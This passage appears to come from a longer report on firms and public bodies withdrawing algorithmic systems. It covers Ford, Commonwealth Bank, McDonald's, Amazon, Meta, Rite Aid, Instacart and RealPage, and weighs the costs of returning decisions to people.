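In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after its automated quality tools fell short. Kumar Galhotra, its chief operating officer, told reporters that Ford had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could feed its design requirements to AI and get a high-quality product. Neither specified which decisions the tools made. The tools may have passed designs that an engineer would once have checked, or only failed to flag problems to the engineers who still checked the designs.

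Ford seems to have lost its expertise before it discovered how much its AI tools depended on it. Many experienced employees left before anyone could pass their knowledge on to the AI systems, Poon said in Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026). He was vague about why they had left, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). A later article, Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026), traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring meant to reduce bureaucracy. On that account, AI was not the reason the engineers left. Not all of the 350 were returning to Ford, since some came from suppliers or other carmakers and others already worked there. The company's written statement, quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, mentions only internal promotions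 and new talent.

Ford's defects were obvious. When it launched a redesigned Super Duty pickup in 2023, hundreds of faults forced it to slow production and hold finished trucks for manual inspection, which Carscoops says cost it $1 billion. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In July 2025 Ford broke the record for the most recalls by a carmaker in a single year.

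The veterans now run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They also mentor younger engineers, retrain the AI tools and improve their training data. One team found early in testing that part of a new manual tailgate closure for the Explorer did not work. If the reviewers can hold up a design until someone corrects it, the change is a partial revocation. If they only advise, it is closer to a repair. Ford describes them as eliminating failure points, which suggests that they have some power to require changes.

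Ford has kept using AI. It runs more than 100,000 AI-powered software tests and can repeat them all after a late change to the code. On the assembly line, a camera system built from ordinary smartphones checks hoses and electrical connections and alerts the operator, who makes the correction. Ford told Rogelberg that it had more than 1,000 such cameras in 33 plants.

Rosenholtz concludes that Ford brought people back temporarily to train their own replacements. Ford has not called the jobs temporary, but it would need the veterans less as the tools incorporated more of their knowledge. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has also predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States.

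Even a firm that cared only about profit would have hired the 350 engineers, because they cost Ford far less than its recalls did. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year, which is only an assumption, the total would be $70 million, less than 2% of what recalls cost in 2024.

News reports linked the engineers to Ford's first place among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. The survey, described by the market research company JD Power (2026), counts the problems owners report in the first 90 days of ownership. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than a year earlier. The average for all brands also fell, from 192 to 175, so keeping pace with the industry would account for about two-fifths of Ford's improvement.

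The rest has several possible causes. Ford (2026) credits a 2023 reorganisation that brought engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams under one leader. It also says it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Its largest gain was in infotainment (screens, audio and phone connections), which it attributed to better software. In the same account, Ford puts the number of veteran engineers at roughly 300 and does not mention any disappointment with AI.

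A 90-day survey also cannot measure how long cars will last. The Next Web reported that by late June 2026 Ford had issued 51 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than double the next carmaker's number. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator. That is fair, because many involve vehicles that Ford designed before the veterans arrived. For the same reason, it is too early to know how much the veterans have achieved.

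### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It therefore made the small decision of who should deal with a call and left most of the larger ones to staff. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reported that in July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls staff had to answer.

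The people answering the calls disagreed, telling the union that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The bank would not be open about call volumes, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August, four days before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the 45 cuts. It said its assessment had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant, the Cootamundra Herald reported. According to the union, managers admitted they had not accounted for calls continuing to rise for several months. The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payment.

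The bank reversed the job cuts but did not promise in its statement to remove the bot, so this was not strictly an exit. The reversal was one of the cheapest a firm could make, because the bank still employed the people it needed and did not have to recruit or train anyone.

It is hard to separate the union's influence from the bank's own interest. The bank was paying overtime to answer its phones, so it had a financial reason to keep its telephone staff and might have changed its mind without a dispute. But that might have taken months longer, and by then the 45 would have left and the bank would have had to replace them. The union gave staff who could see the error a way to make senior managers look at it. The union also claimed that the bank lied about call volumes. The bank has admitted less than that, and what it admitted is consistent with a careless forecast.

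The bank has automated much more since. In July 2026 it described a new customer service platform, built with Microsoft, that handles more than two million voice and text conversations a month (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*). A central AI agent works out what each customer wants and routes the request. Simple questions go to a chatbot, fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and customers who seem vulnerable go to a human specialist. The bank had given the voice bot a similar sorting job a year earlier, so it responded to the embarrassment of 2025 by extending that kind of automation.

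In May 2026 the platform resolved 84.6% of self-service text conversations without the customer having to switch to another channel. That figure excludes telephone calls. The contact centre was taking about 50,000 calls a day while the bank was building the system, so the bank may still need many people to answer the phones.

The bank has continued to cut jobs in other areas. It had cut more than 1,000 in 2026 by late September, according to the union's count in Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), including 172 in a technology team that month. The bank said that more than 500 affected staff had moved to other roles, and it attributed the changes to customer needs and ways of working as well as technology. The cuts show that the 2025 reversal set no lasting limit on redundancies, but they do not show that AI replaced 1,000 people.

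### McDonald's drive-through test

In 2021, McDonald's began testing an IBM AI system that took customers' spoken orders at its drive-throughs, and the test eventually covered more than 100 restaurants. Taking an order is closer to a routine task than to a decision, because the customer chooses the meal and the system only has to understand the words. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether firms can take judgements back from algorithms.

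In June 2024 McDonald's told the franchisees who run most of its restaurants that by 26 July it would switch off the AI drive-thru ordering system it had been testing with IBM. Customers had posted TikTok videos of orders the system got wrong. McDonald's declined to comment on the system's accuracy, and IBM defended it as fast and accurate, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. The videos show that mistakes happened but not how often, and McDonald's may have objected as much to the system's cost or speed as to its errors.

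Customers at these restaurants went back to ordering from a person, as Engadget's *McDonald's pauses AI-powered drive-thru voice orders* noted. The change can't have been difficult, because the restaurants still had staff who took orders at the counter and cooked the food, and the rest of the chain had never stopped using people at the drive-through.

McDonald's presented the change as the end of a supplier's contract. It said in a memo that the test had given it confidence that voice ordering would be "part of our restaurants' future", according to Tasting Table's *McDonald's Is Removing Its Current AI Technology From More Than 100 Drive-Thrus*. Restaurant Business reported that the company aimed to decide on a future system by the end of 2024. People took back all the order-taking at the test sites but were expected to give it up again, so this was more like a pause in automation than a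 lasting withdrawal from it.

About a month after McDonald's announcement, its competitor Taco Bell was expanding its own AI ordering, and Taco Bell's parent company, Yum! Brands, had begun testing voice AI at five KFC restaurants in Australia, according to Fortune (2024). This suggests that McDonald's had a problem with one system rather than with AI ordering in general, although Yum's expansion shows only that it expected the technology to be profitable.

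### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon abandoned its recruiting algorithm before it depended on it. Five people familiar with the work told Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to review applicants' CVs and pick the best candidates. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

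Amazon's hiring tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's college or club, and favoured language more typical of men, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Amazon first made the tool treat such terms as neutral. But a model that has learned to favour men can infer an applicant's sex from other details, such as a sport or a turn of phrase, and nobody can list them all in advance. Amazon could not rule out further discrimination of this kind and abandoned the tool by early 2017.

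Amazon may have given up its recruiting tool for the sake of fairness, which would support the reversibility reading, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the tool's bias against women mattered more than its poor results. The tool returned results "almost at random", according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). If so, it was useless for finding good candidates even without the bias, and Amazon lost nothing by dropping it.

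Amazon's recruiters reportedly never relied on the scores alone, so they had kept reading CVs and interviewing people throughout. The case barely counts as an exit because they had little work to take back from the tool. Dastin's sources said that Amazon also kept a much weaker version for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, and that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with attention to diversity.

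### The four cases side by side

| Firm | Work delegated | How the problem came to light | What people took back | Cost of going back | Automation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Some quality control; extent unclear | Defects, recalls and warranty claims | Design reviews and training of AI tools | 350 experienced staff; total undisclosed | Kept |
| Commonwealth Bank | Sorting of incoming calls | Staff saw calls rising | Nothing; 45 jobs stayed | An apology and some exit payments | Expanded |
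| McDonald's | Drive-through orders at 100+ restaurants | Wrong orders, some on video | All order-taking at those sites | Probably small | Switched off, with a replacement planned |
| Amazon | Scoring of job applicants, as an experiment | Its own specialists found bias | Little; recruiters had never stopped | Probably close to nothing | Scrapped, then reportedly attempted again |

All four cases fit the profit reading, since none of these companies is known to have given up an algorithm that was earning more than people would have. All four kept automating, planned to, or reportedly tried again. The cases are more useful as evidence of what makes it practical to go back to using people.

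### What made it feasible to go back

In each case somebody could see that the system was failing. Ford's customers brought their vehicles in for repair, the bank's staff knew how busy they were, and McDonald's customers could tell if they got the wrong food. Amazon's problem was less visible because a rejected applicant could not compare her score with a man's. The company discovered it only because its own specialists examined the results.

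Such failures would probably become harder to notice the longer automation lasted, though this is an inference, since none of these companies automated for long enough to test it. The bank's team leaders could tell that the bot had not reduced their work because they remembered how busy the phones were before it arrived. After ten years, few of them would remember, and an overloaded line might seem normal. Firms also tend to correct the most obvious mistakes first, so the remaining ones are likely to be subtle. Outside measurements can slow this process. Ford could learn from JD Power's survey that its cars were worse than its rivals' even if nobody at the company remembered building better ones.

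The companies could also call on experienced people, and three had never let theirs go. Ford had to recruit, but it could draw on former employees, suppliers and other carmakers that still employed skilled engineers.

Some evidence suggests that rehiring is difficult even soon after a layoff. Lucy Beaumont of the testing company SHL said in Bussewitz (2026), *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, that many people do not want to return to a company that dismissed them, and that those who would consider it ask for more money. Nicole Gorton of the recruitment firm Robert Half warned in Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) that lost institutional knowledge is difficult and expensive to rebuild. Both work for companies that sell hiring services and have an interest in employers taking such warnings seriously, but Ford's experience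 supports their warnings.

A longer delay should make recruitment even harder, though this is also an inference. An engineer who left Ford at 55 in 2019 was 59 when the company began rebuilding its expertise in 2023. If Ford had waited until 2034, the same engineer would have been 70. Suppliers and rivals could provide the missing expertise only if they had kept training engineers, which is unlikely if they had also automated.

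Finally, people still knew how to do the work. McDonald's staff had kept taking orders and Amazon's had kept interviewing alongside the machines. Ford, however, had partly lost its knowledge of how to catch design faults, and is the only one of the four firms that had to spend years regaining it.

Experts cited by Bussewitz say companies often document their procedures poorly and overlook work outside formal job descriptions. Unwritten procedures are lost when the employees who know them leave, and Ford's experience shows that this can happen within a few years. Remembered procedures are also likely to go out of date. An engineer who returns after fifteen years might be an expert in checking cars that are no longer made.

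All of this would raise the return cost over time, but firms can slow the process. Ford's veterans are passing their methods on to younger engineers as well as to the AI tools, so the company may still have people who can judge a design after the veterans retire. Commonwealth Bank's specialists still handle the most sensitive conversations, which keeps them in practice. But an AI assistant now summarises those conversations and suggests replies, and a specialist who has always worked with one may struggle without it.

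## Algorithms withdrawn under public or legal pressure

Ford, McDonald's and Amazon gave up little when they went back to people, because their systems had disappointed them, but a firm that withdraws a working system gives up much more. Outsiders pushed three companies towards doing so: Meta, which owns Facebook; Instacart, a grocery delivery company; and RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. Only in RealPage's case is there good evidence that the algorithm made money for the firms using it. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, came under similar pressure, but its system was inaccurate.

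### Face recognition at Facebook and Rite Aid

In November 2021 Meta announced that Facebook would stop recognising people in photos and videos. The system compared each face with stored numerical descriptions of users' faces, called templates, and suggested whom to tag. Pesenti (2021) wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in and that Meta would delete over a billion templates.

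In a 2014 test on a standard set of photos, Facebook's DeepFace software matched faces almost as accurately as people did. It is much less clear whether the system was profitable. Facebook didn't charge for it, so any gain came indirectly, from people posting and viewing more photos and therefore seeing more ads. Forrester's *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform* suggests that Facebook may have decided the feature was no longer worth its costs.

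Those costs were partly legal. Facebook (now Meta) had agreed to pay $650 million to users in Illinois, where companies need a person's consent to collect face data. The company could easily afford this, as it was about eight days of its 2020 profit, but other states could sue too. Texas did in 2022, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

Meta shut the system down without a court order. Pesenti attributed the decision to growing public concern and to regulators' failure to set clear rules. The shutdown came within weeks of the announcement, six years after the first Illinois lawsuit. It also affected blind users, because Facebook's automatic photo descriptions, which had named people in about 4% of photos, would no longer do so.

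Facebook users went back to tagging their friends by hand. The company's staff had never done the tagging, so this was a revocation only in a loose sense.

Meta also kept the means to resume face recognition. It retained DeepFace, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021), and Pesenti wrote that face recognition remained useful for unlocking accounts, verifying identity and preventing fraud. In October 2024, less than three years after the shutdown, Meta began testing face recognition for two of these narrower uses. One test compared faces in suspected scam advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures, and the other compared a locked-out user's video selfie with the pictures on the account. Deleting the templates had not made a return difficult, because Facebook still had the photos and could make new templates wherever users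 and the law allowed it.

Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When the system reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them or call the police. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, said the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It also said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, though it disputed the allegations.

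Rite Aid had stopped using the system three years before the ban, so the ban prevented a return but did not cause the exit. The system was inaccurate and led staff to accuse innocent customers, so it was probably not worth much to the company. The case is therefore weak evidence that a firm can give up an algorithm that serves it well. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so no one will learn whether it would have tried again. The ban did not apply to other retailers.

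### Instacart's price tests

Instacart delivers groceries from other companies' shops. In 2022 it paid $59 million for Eversight, whose software lets retailers test how shoppers react to higher or lower prices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). During a test, customers ordering the same item from the same shop at the same time could see different prices. The aim was to learn what customers would pay, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The retailer decided to run the test, and the software determined which price each customer saw.

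Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, investigated Instacart's price tests with two campaigning groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union. More than 400 volunteers simultaneously added the same items from the same shops to their online baskets and compared prices. Shopifreaks' *Instacart ends its controversial dynamic price testing program* (2025) reports that nearly 75% of the items had more than one price. Some had as many as five, and an item's highest price could be up to 23% above its lowest.

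Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) says the experiments could cost a family up to $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the higher prices. Instacart said it assigned prices at random and did not use shoppers' personal data. If so, a family that paid a higher price for eggs one week might pay a lower price for bread the next, unless the software kept the same customers in the higher-priced group.

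Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, within two weeks of the investigation's publication. The FTC was looking into its pricing, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had demanded action the week before. Instacart had also just agreed to pay $60 million to settle a separate FTC case about its fees and marketing. Instacart said the tests had involved a small number of retailers and left some people questioning the prices they saw.

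It is unclear whether the tests raised anyone's profits. Retailers profit from a price test mainly by learning from it, and they kept whatever they had already learned. They also still set their own prices on Instacart and may charge different prices at different shops, according to Asianet Newsable's *Instacart Pulls Plug On AI-Driven Grocery Pricing Tests After Shopper Backlash* (2025). Instacart abolished the job of deciding which customer would see which price, so nobody had to take it over. It ended the tests quickly and completely, and may have lost very little by doing so.

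### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage's software set, or helped set, the rent on millions of apartments. Much of what is known about it comes from the complaint reproduced in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). No court has tested the complaint's allegations at trial, although many quote RealPage's own documents.

Landlords who used RealPage's two main products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, gave the company private data every night. The data included the rents tenants had actually agreed to, after discounts, and which apartments would soon be empty. The software then priced each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in a building, in several steps:

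1. It identified similar buildings nearby and calculated the range of rents in their signed leases.
2. It forecast how many apartments would become vacant and how many people would apply for them, and checked whether the building was signing enough leases.
3. It estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each possible rent.
4. It recommended a rent for the floor plan, then adjusted it for each apartment's features and for the date on which the lease would end.

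Some of the software's rules favoured higher rents. It would not recommend a rent below the bottom of the local range, but it could recommend one above the top. If too many leases were due to end in the same month, it raised the price of leases ending then, but it never lowered the price of leases ending in a month with few vacancies.

Each morning a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or choose a different one. Accepting was easier because the manager could approve many recommendations at once but had to give a written reason for each rejection. A RealPage adviser who disagreed with the manager could also take the matter to the manager's superior.

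Landlords could also set the software to accept its own rent recommendations automatically. The preset limits allowed rents to change by up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that reluctant landlords turn on automatic acceptance with limits of 0%, so that it changed nothing. The adviser then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. This shows how a firm can hand over a decision gradually without ever choosing to hand over all of it.

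How much landlords had delegated to the software depends on the measure. Between 2017 and mid-2023, they set rents within 1% of its recommendation only 40% to 50% of the time, but within 5% more than 85% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of delegation than it seems, because 5% of a $1,500 rent is $75 a month, and an experienced manager might often have come that close without the software. But even a manager who rejected every recommendation used rents the software had adjusted, because it calculated the prices of individual apartments afterwards.

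### Whether the software raised rents

RealPage told prospective customers that its data could help them outperform competing buildings by 2% to 7%. Landlords also seem to have believed that YieldStar, RealPage's pricing software, gave them an advantage. One said they got chills thinking "what a disadvantage we'd be at if we hadn't adopted YieldStar".

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) provides independent evidence by comparing buildings with and without pricing software in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The paper distinguishes two ways the software could help landlords, either by letting each one respond faster to the market or by leading them to charge the rents that would maximise their combined profits, as if they were coordinating.

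In a recession, a landlord who responds quickly to the market cuts rents to fill apartments, whereas coordinating landlords keep rents up. Between 2008 and 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings without it and had fewer empty apartments. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The software therefore did help landlords respond to the market.

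Calder-Wang and Kim then looked for coordination. Where more buildings in a neighbourhood used the same software, those buildings had higher rents and more vacancies. Faster responses alone would not produce that pattern, though rising costs in those neighbourhoods might. To separate the two explanations, they estimated how readily renters in ten cities would switch between buildings. They then worked out what each building's costs must have been if its landlord was maximising its own profit, and if all the users were maximising their joint profit. The second assumption gave more plausible costs, but only among landlords using the same software.

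They estimate that this added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment in 2019, or about $1.3 billion a year across the 4.2 million apartments whose landlords used the software. Other estimates are higher. Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) presented days later give $53 a month, and a White House study put the cost at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

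The size and cause of the effect are thus uncertain. Landlords who pool information may charge different rents even if each pursues only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing this from collusion. RealPage says that its use of private data led to lower rents, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The recession figures give that claim some support, but only for a recession.

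But both effects are profitable for a landlord. RealPage's software was probably an outcompeting algorithm before legal costs, so its case tests the profit reading better than Zillow's or Klarna's.

### What the settlements forbid and still allow

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants the following January. It announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The process took about three and a half years from the first tenant suits to the judge's approval, compared with two weeks at Instacart.

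The settlement lets RealPage keep selling its software but changes how it works. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which the table compares with the practices alleged in the complaint.

| Feature | Alleged practice | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' private data in daily recommendations | Used at nearly every step | Forbidden, with two narrow exceptions |
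| Rivals' private data in training the models | Millions of leases, regularly updated | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from current leases |
| Limits on recommended rents | Firm minimum, flexible maximum | Equal leeway in both directions, set by the landlord |
| Automatic acceptance | Preset limits, which advisers pressed landlords to widen | Allowed if each landlord sets its own limits |
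| Rejecting a recommendation | Written reason and possible escalation | RealPage may not obstruct it or reward acceptance |

The first exception lets RealPage use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area when a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building. The second lets RealPage make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024. An independent monitor will check RealPage's compliance for at least three years. The judgment lasts seven years, but the Justice Department can end it after four.

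RealPage's software remained in use after the company settled with the Justice Department, so this was not an exit. It was closer to a repair imposed by law, although the terms on automatic acceptance and rejections return some authority to landlords and their staff. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a commentary by the law firm Taft, tells landlords they can continue "mostly with business as usual". RealPage's lawyer welcomed the settlement as confirmation that the company's past and planned changes to its products were legal, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

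The remaining software might still align rents. Suppose two competing landlords with fewer vacancies than usual use the same model, and neither one's private data is used to advise the other. The model may still recommend similar rent increases to both. The American Antitrust Institute raised this problem in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), asking the Justice Department how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules.

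Landlords settled separately. Greystar, one of the country's largest, paid several states $7 million and agreed not to set rents with RealPage, according to WSOC-TV. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, has its own pricing software, called RaMI. It may keep using RaMI as long as the software doesn't use other landlords' private data or combine data from different owners, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). It may also use another company's software if the pricing algorithm was not trained on data from outside Willow Bridge, a condition that seems to rule out even RealPage's revised models. If Willow Bridge relies on RaMI instead, it will have replaced one algorithm with another without returning pricing decisions to its staff.

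RealPage and the landlords also agreed to pay tenants about $360 million, without admitting wrongdoing, in settlements the court approved in October 2026. The settlements cover rent paid between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. If the software added $25 a month throughout that time, landlords collected nearly $9 billion extra, and the payment is about 4% of that amount. The comparison is rough because the $9 billion includes landlords who were not part of the settlements. But if the estimate is even approximately right, using the software was profitable even after paying the tenants.

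### Rules that bind every competitor

Rules that apply to every landlord in a city have a different effect from one landlord's decision to stop using a pricing algorithm. In a hypothetical example, the algorithm earns each landlord $20 per apartment a month by responding faster to the market and another $25 by coordinating rents. If only one landlord goes back to human pricing, it loses the $20 but keeps most of the $25, because its rivals' rents are still high. It might also win tenants by charging slightly less than they do.

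A management company that stops using the software risks losing clients. Companies such as Willow Bridge and Greystar manage buildings for many owners, who can compare results. An owner who sees the building next door earning $20 more per apartment can hire a company that still uses the software.

If a law makes all the landlords go back to human pricing, each loses the full $45, which is more than it would lose by going back alone. But no landlord falls behind another, and owners gain nothing by changing managers. In the earlier example of all firms going back at once, customers paid for the return through higher prices. Here renters would benefit, because the $25 came from them.

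American cities and states have begun to pass laws restricting rent-pricing software. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 local laws, 13 of them already in force. San Francisco's law, from October 2024, forbids landlords to use software that processes competitors' private data to advise on rents or occupancy. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and each month of use in each apartment may count as a separate violation.

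A penalty that large can make a profitable algorithm unprofitable. For a building with 300 apartments, the maximum is $300,000 a month, while an extra $25 per apartment brings in $7,500 a month. A landlord who expected to pay the maximum if caught would lose money on average by using the software once the chance of being caught exceeded 2.5%. At an extra $70 per apartment, the threshold would be 7%.

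Landlords may obey these laws only to protect their profits, so the laws are stronger evidence that a society can take decisions back from algorithms than that a firm can.

It is too early to tell whether landlords will comply with the laws. In July and August 2026, tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia sued large landlords, including Greystar, alleging that they used prohibited software. These lawsuits may mostly concern the months when landlords and suppliers were still changing their systems. Morgan Lewis points out that subscribing to RealPage does not prove that a landlord used the prohibited functions.

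Most of the local laws, like the settlements, restrict shared data or coordination but leave landlords free to automate. New York State's law, in force since December 2025, goes further and bans software that recommends rents, renewal terms or ideal occupancy levels, according to Newsday. Read broadly, the law would return rent-setting to people across the state. RealPage sued to block it, and in January 2026 the state's attorney general asked the court to dismiss the suit, Multifamily Dive reported.

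Pricing algorithms are unusually easy to regulate in rental housing. Apartments compete mainly with others nearby, so a city's rules can cover nearly all of a landlord's competitors, and landlords cannot move their buildings abroad. A law that stopped one country's manufacturers from using an algorithm, by contrast, would leave them competing with foreign firms that still used it. RealPage also estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for such software, so a settlement with that one company changed the software used by most landlords who set rents this way.

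### Whether firms with thin margins could do the same

These companies could afford to withdraw their algorithms, and some may have given up very little by doing so. Meta was making tens of billions of dollars a year and never charged for face recognition. Renters need somewhere to live and often have few landlords to choose from. The complaint identifies 595 postcodes in which five or fewer landlords manage more than half of the apartments in larger buildings.

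The landlords' loss may also be small, since $25 is 1.7% of a $1,500 rent. According to a PYMNTS article, coordination is worth little to landlords whose buildings are nearly full. If one building raises its rents, its full neighbours have no room for the tenants who leave, so they were hardly competing for those tenants.

A firm with a thin profit margin is much less able to afford giving up an algorithm. A supermarket that makes $2 of profit on every $100 of sales would lose most of its profit if it gave up an algorithm worth 1.7% of sales. It might not survive if its competitors kept theirs.

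Two of the cases involve such industries, but neither refutes the objection. Instacart's retail partners were mostly grocers, and they stayed in business after Instacart ended its price tests. However, only a few had taken part in the tests, and Instacart, not the grocers, decided to end them. Rite Aid gave up face recognition while in serious financial trouble, but there is little sign that the system was helping the company.

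If a rule made all supermarkets give up the algorithm together, they could recover much of the loss by raising prices. Their thin margins would then matter less than whether the rule covered every serious competitor. The RealPage case supports only part of this argument. It shows that courts and legislators can change a profitable algorithm across most of an industry, but the landlords already had comfortable margins, and most of them may keep using software to set rents.

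## How often firms withdraw algorithms, and the reasons they give

The companies described so far, from Zillow to RealPage, all attracted publicity, so their cases cannot show how often firms withdraw algorithms or why they usually do. Two groups of researchers have collected cases more systematically. Recruitment, testing and research companies have also surveyed employers and workers about jobs that firms cut because of AI and later refilled.

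### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns against harmful algorithms by reading every report posted before January 2024 in three databases of AI incidents, consulting activists and academics, and searching for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose 40 with enough public documentation to reconstruct what had happened. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems, but this 60% rate may not hold for all such campaigns, because those that fail early leave few documents and so were less likely to be included. The researchers also counted a system as abandoned if just one of the organisations using it had dropped it.

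The campaigns tended to go through six phases:

1. Discovery: the public learns that a system exists or that it causes harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting official records.
3. Dissemination: they publicise the evidence through the press, social media or protests.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds, sometimes by denying the problem at first.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, keeps it unchanged or abandons it, or the law forces the owner to stop.
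6. Death: the owner moves to another process, and people whom the system harmed may seek redress.

Some cases skip or repeat a phase. Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association released in February 2022, went through the phases quickly. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the charity had dismissed its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and planned to direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. One of the charity's executives accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation. Two days after her post, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down. Johnson and colleagues' timeline does not show the helpline staff returning, so this was an exit but apparently not a revocation.

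Owners gave up most of the abandoned systems voluntarily. Oregon's human services department, for example, dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story, although its pilot had been running for four years. When courts or regulators forced an exit, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to overturn an algorithm that set home care budgets. New laws banning a particular kind of algorithm ended its use faster than lawsuits under existing laws.

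The difference in speed partly reflects how much owners wanted to keep their systems. Critics have no reason to sue an owner who withdraws a system after two weeks, so most of the systems that reach court are ones their owners think are worth defending. The profit reading would predict this pattern, though an official's pride or a department's budget can also make a system worth defending.

Owners also found it much easier to abandon a stand-alone product such as a chatbot than a system that other procedures depended on. After a court invalidated the algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, officials had to improvise a new process and train people to make the assessments. The owner of a chatbot seldom has to do this. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners plan and budget for a replacement process before they need one.

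The Arkansas case is one of the clearest revocations in the collection. Another came in Britain in 2020, when exam boards used an algorithm to grade students whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic. After protests, the boards withdrew the algorithm's grades within about a week and used teachers' assessments instead. This return to human judgment was far easier than the one in Arkansas because teachers knew their students and had already assessed them.

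Neither organisation had competitors that could undercut it. Public bodies ran about two-thirds of the 40 systems, and companies ran about a dozen. Several of the companies' systems, such as Twitter's photo-cropping tool and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, did work that employees had never done. The collection therefore shows that organisations can return important decisions to people, but it includes few firms that did so under competitive pressure.

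Even owners that stopped using a system completely usually let its past decisions stand. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody re-read the CVs that an abandoned hiring tool had rejected or reopened the child welfare cases that a screening tool had closed. The British exam boards were an exception, as was Idaho, which restored the budgets its algorithm had cut.

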